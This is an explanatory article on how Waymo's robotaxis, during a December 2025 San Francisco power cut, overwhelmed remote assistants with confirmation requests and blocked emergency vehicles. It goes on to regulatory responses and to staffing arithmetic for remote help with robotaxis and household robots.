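On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But they sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution that dated from the company's early deployment. These requests created a backlog, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

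In a timeline for the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals were out by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Around 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and started parking its cars or calling them back to the depot. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for an assistant.

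A shortage of assistants can't fully explain the delays. At 30 seconds per answer, 70 people could answer 8,400 requests an hour, more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed all day. If Waymo had roughly that many people on duty in December, something else must have slowed them down. Answers may have taken minutes because the junctions were jammed and human drivers weren't taking turns. Perhaps too few assistants had the right certificate, or cars sent several requests from the same junction.

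Before Waymo gave its account, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, wondered in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* whether the cars had instead lost their wireless connection or rejected every suggestion the assistants made. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, so lost connections may have contributed. Smith also suspected poor queue management, which he had seen elsewhere in the industry. Pictures from that evening showed Waymo cars blocking one another. If car A can't move until car B does, an assistant who answers A first wastes time, and a system that treats each car separately won't detect that A depends on B.

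Koopman blamed Waymo's management more than the cars' software. He told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and that the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. The city's records support him on the timing. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car out of their way at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., and emergency dispatchers began calling the company at around 3 p.m. Reports of trouble from the public and city staff peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because hundreds of cars can't leave jammed streets at once.

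### Fewer questions, or more people?

Waymo is mainly trying to reduce the number of confirmation requests from its cars. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark junctions with fewer requests. It has also set up an internal alert that detects a sudden rise in requests. Reducing requests lengthens the neglect time in the formula and is cheaper than keeping hundreds of extra people on call for a rare blackout.

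Removing a human check could let more mistakes through, but the risk seems acceptable at dark traffic signals. The cars had already crossed thousands of them, and a car that waits in a junction is itself a hazard. A car that has stopped for a school bus, however, can safely wait. Designers could therefore set a default for each type of question for when nobody answers. Aurora has a general default, in which its lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no specialist responds.

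On the industry's scale of driving automation, a level 4 vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle relies on someone to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. He has long wanted the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard of safety, so that stopping anywhere would not qualify.

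The new blackout setting also addresses only one problem. An earthquake could break roads, fill the streets with people and cut communications at once, and the cars would then need help with many different problems but be unable to reach remote operators. Missy Cummings, a co-author of the 2008 drone study who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such failures. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she and Koopman would both impose extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. Waymo told the California commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that its rules needed to address.

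Operators can also limit demand on remote staff by running fewer cars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will bring in more people, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Reducing the number of cars works best before a queue forms, while the cars can still reach a parking place.

### Police and firefighters as unplanned helpers

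Other people sometimes had to move Waymo cars when the company could not. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. came across a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. At about 5:40 p.m., another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue, although the city had twice told driverless-car companies to avoid the area. One city bus or tram waited 41 minutes behind a stationary Waymo car.

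Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold, while the emergency number was receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day. One hotline call lasted 53 minutes. The agency cautions that most of the extra emergency calls were unrelated to driverless cars, and that it can't separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout in its records.

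Thirty-one calls in five hours would keep one person busy for about half of that time if each took five minutes. Other callers may have used the line too, but a few people assigned only to it could probably have answered the dispatchers promptly. Waymo said that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline, which suggests that the two services were not separate enough.

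KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that city officials questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026 and objected to first responders becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo said its own crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two. The city had documented at least four cases of first responders moving cars and thought the true number was higher. A Waymo manager accepted full responsibility for the communication gaps that evening. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, records that both sides agreed the company relied too much on first responders.

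The officials were less satisfied with what Waymo would disclose or promise. It would not reveal its ratio of remote staff to cars, how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many people it had added for emergencies. It also would not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, said afterwards that Waymo's support was adequate for day-to-day work but not for disasters. The city wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

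A California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The person who answers may still be unable to move the car, and retrieving it takes far longer than answering a question. If a crew needs 45 minutes per car, 62 retrievals take as much working time as 5,580 half-minute answers. The Fourth of July gridlock near the Golden Gate Bridge came three days after the deadline. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that a California congressman then proposed a federal law on hotlines and training for first responders.

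### Remote help for household robots

The same calculation applies to household robots that depend on remote operators, who may have to do more than answer questions. When the company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it said that its staff could, with the owner's consent, remotely guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. When an operator guides a robot through a whole chore, the interaction time is as long as the chore.

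Suppose, again for illustration, that 10,000 household robots each need 15 minutes of teleoperation a day. Spread evenly over 24 hours, this keeps about 104 operators busy, a fan-out of 96. But if half of the sessions fall between six and eight in the evening, because people want their kitchens cleaned after dinner, the company needs 625 operators during those two hours, and the fan-out drops to 16. At $20 an hour, teleoperation would cost about $150 a month for each robot, not including pay for the time operators spend waiting for work. If each robot needed only ten half-minute answers a day instead, the average would fall to about 35 operators. Having customers in several time zones would also lower the peak, but operators far from the home would have longer delays, which matter more for steering an arm than for answering questions.

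Homes are easier than streets in one respect, because a robot that stops in the middle of folding laundry can usually wait an hour without harming anyone. A company can therefore let help requests queue up or ask owners to book a time. A robot holding a pan of hot oil or helping someone out of a bath can't wait that long. Before it starts such a task, it needs either an operator who is already connected or a way to finish safely alone.

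Household robots can also all need help at once. A faulty software update might make thousands of them fail at the same chore on the same morning, and a network failure could cut them all off from their operators. Owners would then have to deal with the robots themselves.
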